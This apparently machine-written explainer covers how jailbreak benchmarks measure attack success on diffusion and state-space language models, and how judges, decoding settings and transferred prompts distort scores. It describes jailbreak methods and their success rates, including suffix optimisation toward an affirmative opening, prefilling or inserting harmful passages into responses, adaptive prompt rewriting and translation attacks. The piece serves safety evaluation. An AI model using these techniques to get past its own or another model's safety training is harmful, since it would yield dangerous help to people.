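# Jailbreak benchmarks on new model architectures: telling real robustness from benchmark mismatch

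## What a jailbreak benchmark measures and what a new architecture changes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help it would normally refuse, and a jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how often such inputs succeed. Researchers built most of these benchmarks by attacking a few chat models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models are a newer kind that fills in many parts of a response at once. An attack designed for a diffusion model can succeed most of the time even when well-known attacks almost never do. *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaDA-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model gave harmful answers to 2% and 0% of requests under two standard attacks and to 86% under a tailored one, so an evaluator who ran only the standard attacks would have reported that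 it was very safe.

### The parts of a benchmark

The benchmark that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, published is a convenient one to take apart. It starts from a list of harmful requests, 100 of them in ten categories of misuse. An attack turns each request into a prompt, and the target model responds to the prompt. A judge, which may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model, then looks at the response and decides whether it counts as a success for the attacker. In their notation, an attacker with a harmful goal $G$ has to

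$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True},$$

where $P$ is a prompt of any length, made of tokens (the words and word-pieces in which language models handle text).

Benchmarks sum up the outcome as the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that the judge counts as harmful. For an attack $a$, a target model $M$, a judge $J$ that returns 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise, and requests $g_1, \dots, g_N$,

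$$\mathrm{ASR}(a, M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(M(a(g_i)),\, g_i\big).$$

Suppose an evaluator sends a benchmark's 200 requests to a model without any attack, and the judge counts 12 responses as harmful. The ASR is then 6%, called the plain-request rate. On the same model, one attack gets 30 harmful responses (15%) and another gets 150 (75%).

The ASR also depends on the requests and the judge. Chao and colleagues measured a slightly lower ASR for one well-known attack than earlier papers had, and they attributed the drop mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. The attack budget, meaning the attempts, computation or expert time that the attack may use, also affects the ASR, so an ASR reported without it is hard to interpret. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who may try ten times on each request succeeds on about 40% of them, since $1 -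 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$.

### How three kinds of model produce a response

Nearly all well-known chatbots are autoregressive models. Such a model takes the prompt, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, picks a token, attaches it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens as

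$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}).$$

Each factor depends only on earlier tokens, and the model cannot go back to change a token it has written. The opening of a response therefore strongly influences the rest, and several well-known attacks rely on the assumption that a response that opens by agreeing to help will go on to help. The formula also gives an exact probability for any text, so an attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can measure how likely the model is to produce a given response.

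LLaDA, the diffusion model that Nie and colleagues trained, generates tokens in a different order. For example, the person running the model might choose in advance a response length of eight tokens and four denoising steps.

1. The response begins as eight masks, blank positions placed after the prompt.
2. The model looks at the prompt and all eight positions together and predicts a token for every mask at once.
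3. It keeps the two predictions in which it has most confidence and masks the other six again.
4. In the next step it predicts those six afresh, now with two tokens in view that may stand anywhere in the response, and keeps two more. After four steps no mask is left.

To lower the masked share of the response from $t$ to $s$, the model masks again a fraction $s/t$ of the tokens it has just predicted. Going from 1 to 0.75, that is three quarters (six of eight), and from 0.75 to 0.5, it is two thirds (four of six). In theory, the model should choose these tokens at random, but Nie and colleagues found that keeping the tokens it predicted with high confidence works well. They also describe a variant that splits the response into blocks and denoises them one at a time, from left to right.

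In LLaDA, a token near the start may depend on one near the end, so the opening has no special influence over the rest. The probability of a text also can't be computed as an exact product of token probabilities. Nie and colleagues train on a bound on that probability, and an attack that tries to raise the probability of a chosen response has to use an estimate. An attack that relies on the opening's influence or on exact probabilities, as it can with autoregressive models, may fail on LLaDA for reasons unrelated to how well the model's developers taught it to refuse.

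State-space models change something else. A transformer, the design behind most autoregressive models, keeps every earlier token available and looks back at all of them before it writes the next. A state-space model carries what it has read in a fixed-size internal state, which it updates as each token arrives. In simplified form, a layer computes

$$h_i = A_i\, h_{i-1} + B_i\, x_i, \qquad y_i = C_i\, h_i,$$

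where $x_i$ represents the current token, $h_i$ is the state after that token, and $y_i$ is the output from which later parts of the model work out the next token. In Mamba, the best-known design of this type, the matrices depend on the token, so some tokens leave a lasting trace in the state and others fade. The model still writes one token at a time, which makes it autoregressive in the strict sense, and the product formula above still holds for it.

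A state-space model differs from a transformer in how it reads the prompt. An attack that relies on how the response begins should work as it does on a transformer. An attack that needs the model to retrieve exact wording from far back in a long prompt may fail because the state no longer holds that detail. ASR doesn't separate this kind of failure from a refusal, since both count as failed attacks. Many released models mix state-space layers with transformer layers, so the effect is likely to vary between models.

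### Diffusion models now in use

The question was fairly academic when LLaDA appeared in early 2025, but it has become more practical since. Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma with open weights in June 2026, so anyone can download and run it. The launch post, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), compares ordinary language models to a typewriter and the new model to a printing press that stamps a whole block of text at once. Mercury 3, the successor to Mercury 2.5, is a commercial product that customers use through an API, an interface for sending text in and getting text back. Inception's launch post of October 2026, *Diffusion at Scale*, gives the model's speed as 1,068 tokens a second and lists customer support, tutoring and web browsing among its uses. A company that wants to offer such a model to students needs to know how far it can trust a reassuring jailbreak score.

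These models also differ from LLaDA, and from one another, in ways that matter for testing. The original LLaDA never changes a token once it has kept it. DiffusionGemma starts each block of 256 tokens from random tokens instead of masks. It can revise any token while it is still working on the block, then freezes the block permanently (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). It takes up to 48 denoising steps per block but averages about 12. LLaDA2.1, released in sizes of 16 and 100 billion parameters (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *LLaDA2.1*), starts from masks but can also replace a token it has already written when it becomes confident enough in another. It also has a setting that lets it return to earlier blocks.

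Some of them can also write autoregressively. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that can write autoregressively, by diffusion, or in a mixed mode in which diffusion drafts several tokens and the autoregressive mode checks them. DiffusionGemma, which began as an ordinary Gemma 4 model, can still write from left to right. For models like these, "the target" has to mean the weights together with the mode, the number of steps and the thresholds, because the same model might refuse a request in one mode and comply in another.

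### What the attacker can see and change

An ASR also depends on the access level, which is what the attacker can see of the model and what they can change. Four levels cover most attacks in the literature.

| Access level | What the attacker can do | What changes on a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Text input only | Send prompts and read the finished responses | Nothing |
| Part of the response | Fix some words of the response and let the model complete it | The fixed words can stand anywhere, where an autoregressive model can only continue from an opening |
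| Output probabilities | Read how likely the model finds each candidate token | There are probabilities for every open position at every denoising step |
| Weights | Inspect the model's internals and optimise an attack against them | The probability of a whole response is an estimate, no longer exact |

Researchers call the first level black-box and the last white-box, but they classify the middle levels differently. JailbreakBench puts attacks that use output probabilities in a separate category. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits "black-box" to attackers who only send text and read responses, and counts as white-box any attack that writes into the response or reads the intermediate denoising steps. Which levels are realistic depends more on the deployment than on the architecture. Anyone who downloads DiffusionGemma has all four levels of access,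 while an API customer has whatever the seller exposes, often only the first level.

The attacks on LLaDA-Instruct differed in access as well as in how well they fit the model, so the gap in their success rates cannot all be credited to fit. The two standard attacks, which scored 2% and 0%, reached the model as finished prompts, whereas the tailored attack, which scored 86%, writes into the response while the model is producing it. In the same experiment, an attack from the autoregressive literature that fixes the opening of the response reached 70%, so tailoring alone has to explain a much smaller gap than the one between 86% and 2%.

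A benchmark's rules can exclude such an attack. Chao and colleagues let the attacker control only the prompt $P$ and do not allow attackers to fill in part of the response. This was a reasonable way to keep results comparable across chat models, but an evaluator who followed the rule on LLaDA-Instruct would never have run the attack that worked best.

### Static, transfer and adaptive attacks

Attacks also differ in how closely they are tailored to the target. A static attack uses the same set of prompts on every model. A transfer attack is developed on one model and then tried on another. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised for the particular model or defence under test.

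JailbreakBench contains all three, and the choice between them can matter a lot even among ordinary chat models. Its static attack, a popular hand-written prompt, succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, and on none with Meta's Llama-2 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GCG, an attack that optimises its prompts using the model's weights, reached 80% when Chao and colleagues ran it on Vicuna. They had no weights for the OpenAI models, so they reused the Vicuna prompts, which succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. The 4% alone doesn't establish how GPT-4 would fare against prompts optimised on its own weights.

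An attack with the same name can be run adaptively or with a fixed set of prompts. PAIR is a text-only method in which a second language model rewrites a prompt after seeing how the target responded, so it is normally adaptive. Zhang and colleagues instead tested LLaDA-Instruct on PAIR prompts prepared in advance, and the ASR was 0%. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports an ASR of 48% on the same model when PAIR could work from the model's own responses, with at most nine queries per request. The two studies used different judges and test protocols, so the comparison is rough. Still, when a table lists a PAIR score, readers most need to know how the evaluator ran the attack.

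### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

What an evaluator usually wants to know is how often the strongest attacker could succeed, given some level of access and some budget. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all attacks within those limits. The worst-case ASR is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}^{*}(M) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(a, M) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ASR}(a_k, M) \quad \text{for every attack } a_k \text{ in } \mathcal{A}.$$

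A benchmark runs only a few of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, so the success rate it measures is a lower bound on that of the best attack in the set, and may be far below it. If one attack succeeds on 80% of requests, the model is weak at that level of access, but if five attacks fail, the model may still be vulnerable to others. Chao and colleagues note that attacks developed on an undefended model and carried over to a defended one give only "a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate". The same is true of attacks carried over from one architecture to another.

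Their results for Llama-2 show how loose the bound can be. The hand-written prompt and PAIR both had a 0% success rate, with PAIR averaging 88 queries per request. GCG, which had access to the weights and used about 256,000 queries per request, reached 3%. A fourth attack, which needs output probabilities, reached 90% with an average of 25 queries, not counting the work of preparing the attack beforehand. An evaluator who relied on any of the first three attacks would have reached the wrong verdict. Llama-2 is a plain autoregressive model, the kind these attacks were designed for, so an unfamiliar architecture can't explain their low success rates.

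*Beyond Token Positions* reports a similar pair of figures for a diffusion model. LLaDA-Instruct scored 0.33% under the ReNeLLM attack and 48% under the adaptive run of PAIR, though both attacks need only text input.

The bound assumes that the counted successes are real. A judge that wrongly counts harmless responses as harmful can push the measured ASR above the true one, so an evaluator should read some of the responses before reporting that a model is weak. The measured ASR also varies by chance. An attack that would succeed on 3% of requests in the long run has about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero on 100 requests. The bound holds only for the access and budget used in the attacks, so a high ASR from an attacker with the weights does not show that customers of an API could do the same.

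### Robustness or mismatch

A low ASR on a new architecture can mean that the model resists misuse. He et al. argue that diffusion itself gives some protection, because repeated denoising pulls a response back towards what the model learned in safety training. When they ran GCG on LLaDA-1.5, a later model in the same family, they saw fragments of agreement appear in early denoising steps that later steps often replaced with a refusal. They do not think the protection is complete, since their own text-only attack got past it on open models and on Google's proprietary Gemini Diffusion.

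A low ASR can also result from benchmark mismatch, where the attacks or the scoring do not fit the model. An attack may depend on the model generating text in an order it does not follow, or the judge may misclassify the output. Either problem can produce a low ASR whether or not the model is safe. Zhang and colleagues interpret the resistance of the diffusion models they tested this way, attributing it to the architecture rather than to robustness.

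If the model is robust, the ASR should stay low when someone refits the attack to it at the same access level and with a comparable budget, whereas under mismatch it should rise. Both readings can be partly right about the same model. Mismatch still gives some protection in practice, because people who copy old prompts from the internet will fail against the model too, but that protection lasts only until somebody publishes an attack that fits.

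## Checking what a benchmark assumes about its targets

An evaluator can look for benchmark mismatch before sending the new model a single prompt. The papers behind the main benchmarks record which models their builders worked with, and most parts of a benchmark fit those models in some way. For each part, the evaluator should:

1. Find out which models the builders used when they made it.
2. Write down the property of those models that the part depends on.
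3. Check whether the new model has that property, in the mode and with the settings that the test will use.
4. If it doesn't, work out whether the misfit would push the ASR down, up or in no clear direction.

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are good benchmarks for practising this check. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench together with the GCG attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, and JailbreakBench followed within months. When all three were released, almost every chat model was an autoregressive transformer. Researchers still use them. For example, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on 200 of HarmBench's requests. The table shows what an evaluator would find in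 the three benchmark papers.

| Part | AdvBench (2023) | HarmBench (2024) | JailbreakBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 instructions and 500 harmful strings, which an uncensored Vicuna model generated from examples by the authors | 510 requests that the authors wrote, guided by four companies' usage policies | 100 requests: 55 new, 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition |
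| Attack prompts carried over to other models | Optimised on Vicuna, in one case also on Guanaco | Optimised on Llama 2 and Vicuna, developed on GPT-4, or collected from the internet | Stored prompts from attacks on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Optimisation goal | An affirmative opening, or one exact string | An affirmative opening, in the 7 text methods that optimise a suffix; at least one other method also uses a target string | An affirmative opening stored with every request |
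| Decoding settings | Deterministic for GPT and Claude models, eight samples for PaLM-2 | Greedy, 512 tokens | Greedy, 150 tokens |

### The requests

None of the three papers describes keeping only the requests that one particular model refused, which would make a list poorly suited to new models. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, used the summary as a guide to write requests by hand, and removed or changed those that many people might have innocent reasons to make. The list reflects what those companies prohibited at the time and does not depend on how a model generates text.

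Testing a model with harmful requests and no attack assumes little more than that it follows instructions in English, so the rate at which it complies means much the same on any architecture. This rate already varies widely among autoregressive models. On HarmBench, it was 0.8% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and about 61% for SOLAR 10.7B, whose developers had taken no specific safety measures.

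A model's capability can still distort its result. HarmBench mostly counts a serious attempt as a success for the attacker even if the content is wrong, so a weak model doesn't look safe just because it answers badly. The 100 copyright requests are an exception, because an attack on them succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text. Mazeika and colleagues saw the ASR on these requests rise in the largest models and suspect that smaller ones can't recite the text. A small research model with a new architecture would also look more robust on these requests than it is.

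The lists also contain repeated requests and overlap with one another. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 500 instructions. They modelled HarmBench's standard requests partly on AdvBench, and JailbreakBench took 45 of its 100 requests from the older collections. Doing well on all three is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than doing well on three independent tests.

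The choice of requests can change the ASR even when the model and the attack stay the same. On Vicuna, Chao and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 83% of the AdvBench requests and 58% of those they wrote themselves. They attributed such differences mostly to the mix of topics, though with only 18 AdvBench requests, some of the gap may be chance. Either explanation is a reason to compare a new model with an old one on identical requests, but neither is evidence that the requests themselves favour one architecture.

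### Attack prompts carried over from other models

Stored prompts depend on particular models far more than requests do, because somebody found them by watching a model's responses or computing with its weights. Zou and colleagues made an early measurement of how well such prompts work on other models. They optimised suffixes (strings the attacker appends to the request) on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 requests. The attacker needs the weights of the open models but only text input to the commercial ones.

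| Target | Plain request | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

(The running text of the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 where its table of results has 86.6% and 46.9%, so the figures are approximate.)

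Zou and colleagues suggested that much of the variation in success rates arose because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, which makes it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Work on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. They proposed testing this explanation by building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rates rise. They also noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen prompts before the model received them, which may have lowered its ASR for reasons unrelated to the model.

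Their figures only partly support the ancestry explanation. It fits the gap between the OpenAI models and Claude 2. But suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone worked equally well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they worked better on GPT-3.5 only when Guanaco was added to the optimisation or the attacker could try several suffixes. Adding Guanaco also raised the attack success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. The choice of source models clearly mattered a lot, but kinship with ChatGPT doesn't seem to be the whole reason.

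Longer optimisation could make transfer worse. In one run, the success rate on other models rose during the first half of optimisation and then began to fall, which Zou and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the source models. A prompt that seems to work better on Vicuna may therefore work less well on other models.

Selecting prompts that work on one model can make an equally vulnerable model look safer. Suppose each prompt in a large pool has a 30% chance of working on each of two models, independently. If the builders keep only the prompts that work on the first model, its ASR on the finished benchmark is 100% and the second model's is 30%. In practice the same prompts tend to work on both, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still come from the selection rather than from a difference in safety.

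Researchers had already encountered this problem in tests of language understanding. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the questions that were easy for it, then tested all 18 on the rest. The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model was used as the filter. Filtering hurt the model used as the filter more than the others. Except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, that model typically dropped several places in the ranking and never rose.

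Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in questions that people had written to fool one particular model. RoBERTa-large, the target of two such question sets, scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is more limited, since only two of the models they tested had been targets.

In a jailbreak benchmark, the same bias favours the new model. Prompts chosen because they work on Vicuna make Vicuna look worse, and models unlike it look better by comparison. Phang and colleagues studied only transformers and did not look at jailbreaks, so the size of the effect for a diffusion model is unknown. Their advice to evaluate with a wide range of models, and not to judge a test's difficulty by the model used to build it, still applies. For example, JailbreakBench's hand-written prompt has a 90% success rate on Vicuna, but that doesn't show how well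 the prompt would work on a model it hasn't been tested on.

### The affirmative opening

GCG needs something to optimise towards. Zou and colleagues could have picked a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and a fixed one would be no use for any other request. They picked an opening that agrees to help and restates the request, and left the rest to the model. If $y^*$ is such an opening, $H$ tokens long, the attack looks for a prompt $P$ that makes

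$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(y^*_i \mid P,\, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1}\big)$$

as small as possible, which makes the opening as likely as possible. The goal is useful only if a model that has started this way tends to carry on.

In safety-trained models, the first few words of a response largely determine whether the rest is harmful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, the versions that exist before safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses begin with a short refusal. That made it look almost as safe as the chat model, which began with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time.

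Qi and colleagues then measured, token by token, how far the chat model's probabilities differed from the base model's on harmful answers. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that. When they started the response with progressively more of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. They call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to the training data and the rewards. People who write example responses rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful openings that could be penalized.

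Lyu and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation, which they call autoregressive consistency: a model that predicts the next token tends to continue whatever it has begun. In its idealised form, for a request $x$ and a response $y$, there is for every small $\epsilon$ a position $t_c$ such that

$$p\big(y_{t+1} \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_t\big) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

A base model that has seen the first words of a refusal can already predict the rest, and training has little effect on tokens that the model already predicts well. The size of the gradient on a token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. At $p = 0.1$ this is 0.9, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.01. Training therefore mostly affects the first few words of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues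 prove that, under their assumption and with small enough training steps, the probabilities of later tokens stay close to the base model's. An attacker who gets the model past its opening words then faces something much like the base model.

The assumption is stronger than the evidence for it. On two Llama base models, the measured probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled around 0.5, well below 1. Lyu and colleagues consider 0.5 high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the proof probably explains the direction of the effect better than its strength.

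Attacks can also succeed beyond the opening of a response. An attacker with access to part of the response can insert a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, which succeeded more than 75% of the time on chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families. Training a Llama 2 model to recover from harmful openings cut the success rate of attacks on the opening to 3.8%, but attacks in the middle with harmful passages of the same length still succeeded 18.4% of the time. All these attacks rely on the model continuing from left to right.

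Shallow safety training is apparently still common. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models this way, but relies on Qi and colleagues' work for that claim. Its proposed training method spreads the effect of safety training over a stage in which the model assesses the request before answering, so safety training need not be shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm inside a model become clearer further into a harmful response, when measured at the marker tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. Such a model continues the response despite having the information it needs to stop.

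Attacks that aim for an affirmative opening can fail even on an autoregressive model. Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to resist GCG, partly by penalising the affirmative opening directly. Seven of HarmBench's 16 text methods optimise a suffix, and all seven scored 5.5% or less on this model. TAP, a text-only attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, scored 60.8%. It scored 66.5% on Zephyr, a comparable model without this training, so the training barely helped against it. The average over all 16 methods, one of which is the plain request, was about 19%, which would count as decent robustness in most summaries.

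The same thing could happen on a diffusion model for a different reason. If the affirmative goal doesn't fit the model, the seven suffix methods are likely to fail together and lower the average, although their failures amount to one piece of evidence. An evaluator should report them as a group and look at the best attack before the average.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that testing filters and other additions around a model requires adaptive attacks, but that a fixed collection of attacks is enough to test safety that comes from the model's own training. Their specially trained model partly supports this, since the collection included attacks that broke the model. But the collection worked because some of its attacks did not rely on the affirmative opening, and because TAP adapts to its target. A collection of stored suffixes would have missed the weakness.

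### Decoding settings

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. HarmBench has each model write 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench stops at 150. Mazeika and colleagues fixed HarmBench's length after finding that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% with the phrase-matching judges common in earlier work.

With greedy decoding, an autoregressive model's 150-token response is the beginning of its 512-token response, so the two settings are easy to relate. On LLaDA, the evaluator sets the length in advance, so a response with room for 150 tokens may be a different text from one with room for 512, and in principle one could be a refusal and the other not. DiffusionGemma works in blocks of 256 tokens, so a limit of 150 falls inside the first block and 512 is exactly two blocks.

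Greedy decoding has no exact equivalent on diffusion language models. An evaluator who takes the most probable token at each position must still choose how many denoising steps to run, which predictions to keep after each step, and how large the blocks are. Two evaluators could both report "greedy, 512 tokens" for the same model after testing systems that behave differently. It is hard to predict whether this would raise or lower the ASR, so evaluators should record every setting and test more than one configuration.

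Greedy decoding can also hide risk on ordinary models. Qi and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers got harmful answers just by sampling repeatedly with varied settings, a weakness that a single deterministic response can't reveal. On any architecture, it makes sense to run the benchmark once with its own settings, for comparison with published results, and again with the settings customers will use.

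### Which assumptions hold on which model

Most of these assumptions cause no problems for a state-space model. It is still autoregressive, so the affirmative opening and the decoding settings carry over unchanged. The stored prompts remain a problem, as they would for any model other than Vicuna or Llama 2, and the longest may also be less effective because the model's memory is limited.

Only the requests can safely be reused for LLaDA. The loss in the formula above is no longer exact, and the opening of a response has no special influence on the rest. Lyu and colleagues' proof covers only next-token prediction, but similar reasoning suggests that safety training in a diffusion model may mostly affect the early denoising steps, when almost everything is still masked, because the model should easily complete a refusal once a few of its words are visible. This is speculation, but if it is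 right, an attack would need a different goal to exploit the weakness.

Many newer models fall in between. DiffusionGemma freezes each block before it starts the next, so a first block that agrees to help could influence later blocks much as an opening does in an autoregressive model. It also began as an ordinary Gemma 4 model, so if Zou and colleagues are right that shared ancestry helps prompts transfer, prompts developed on Gemma 4 should transfer to it better than prompts developed on Vicuna. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion can run in a fully autoregressive mode, where all the old assumptions about generation order apply, so its evaluator has to go through the list once for each mode.

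When a benchmark's assumption about its target fails, genuine successes among the affected attacks still count, but failures are hard to interpret. The evaluator should mark those attacks before the run, because it is tempting to decide which ones were unsuitable after seeing the scores.

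## Checking that the score itself is valid

An evaluator needs to know that a new model's ASR is right before asking why it is low. The figure can be wrong even when every attack suits the model. The judge may misclassify responses, the ASR may depend on how many attempts each request received, and the model may refuse less often under its users' settings than it did in the test.

### Errors by the judge

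Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open chat models, with the same 50 AdvBench requests each time, and scored the results with three judges. The simplest was a keyword rule, which counts a response as a success for the attacker if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on human preferences. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored each response using a published rubric called StrongREJECT. These are average ASRs over the three models:

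| Attack (all text input only) | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional framing) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack in the first row relies on safety training being weaker in languages with little training data. It ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under the rubric. The researchers read a final response from Vicuna for each of the 50 requests, and 31 of the responses only translated the request back into English. A translation contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule can count it as a successful attack even though it gives no help with the request.

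None of the three judges is consistently stricter than the others. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception in 150 cases, while the rubric judge found 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses, so they can't tell which judge was right more often. Qwen3-30B also helped run PAP and PAIR, which may have favoured those two attacks under the rubric.

Chao and colleagues collected human labels to choose a judge for JailbreakBench. Three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and the researchers added 100 harmless examples. They then compared six judges with the majority label. The last column below is calculated from the judges' error rates, which imply that about 110 of the 300 responses (37%) were harmful.

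| Judge | Agreement with humans | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed | Share counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |

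On the same 300 responses, the measured ASR ranges from 20% to 74% depending on the judge. The rule-based judge has the lowest agreement, but Llama Guard's errors are more worrying for an evaluator with a suspiciously low ASR, because it missed most of the harmful responses, which makes a model look safe.

Agreement of 90% on this test is also weaker evidence for a new architecture than it seems, because all 200 jailbreak prompts came from attacks on transformers (160 on Vicuna and the rest on Mistral and Llama models).

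*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on other targets, using 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four common judges often did little better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model under test. With plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 58% on Gemma 27B's. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

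The title overstates the case, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. On a complete benchmark run, the same judges would be right much more often. For the same reason, the study can't measure how many harmful responses automatic judges miss altogether. Still, a judge whose accuracy varies this much between ordinary transformers needs to be checked again on more unusual architectures.

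### Responses that a judge was not built for

A judge can be unsuited to the model it scores. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applied two phrase-matching judges to Mamba-130M, a small state-space model with no safety training. One judge looks for refusal phrases and the other for phrases that signal compliance. Both returned 0.0, which Thapliyal calls a protocol mismatch rather than a meaningful comparison.

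That score is a detection rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that a method identifies, rather than an ASR. The same lack of stock phrases would also distort an ASR. The usual keyword rule counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success, so the ASR would be 100% even if the responses were useless. A rule that required a compliance phrase would give 0% on the same responses. The cause is the missing safety training, not the state-space design, so a transformer without safety training would probably have the same problem. Evaluators are likely to encounter it with experimental models, which may not have had safety training yet.

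A diffusion model's response could also refuse in one part and comply in another, for instance if later denoising steps only partly replaced the early fragments of agreement that He and colleagues saw. It is an open question how often finished responses look like this, but common judges would treat them very differently from one another.

A keyword rule counts a mixed response as a refusal because it contains a refusal phrase. The StrongREJECT rubric could do the same. It gives a response the score

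$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

where $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is, and $r$ is 1 if the judge marks it as an explicit refusal and 0 otherwise. Once $r$ is 1, the score is zero no matter how much harmful detail the rest contains. JailbreakBench's instructions to its judge instead ask whether the response contains specific harmful content that addresses the request, so the same text could count as a success. If a diffusion model often produced such mixtures, the first two judges would give it a low ASR that it didn't deserve.

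Two judges can score the same diffusion model differently. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports ASRs of 44.7% from Llama Guard 4 and 38.0% from gpt-oss for an attack that fixes the opening of the response. For a text-only persuasion attack, the ASRs were 3.7% and 8.0%, so neither judge gave consistently higher scores. The paper also counts broken sentences separately, because a reader could otherwise mistake damaged output for safer output. They made up less than 1% of the undefended model's responses, but between 2% and 9.4% when it ran with a defence called DiffuGuard.

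### How the number of attempts changes the score

Most benchmarks count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt on a request independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

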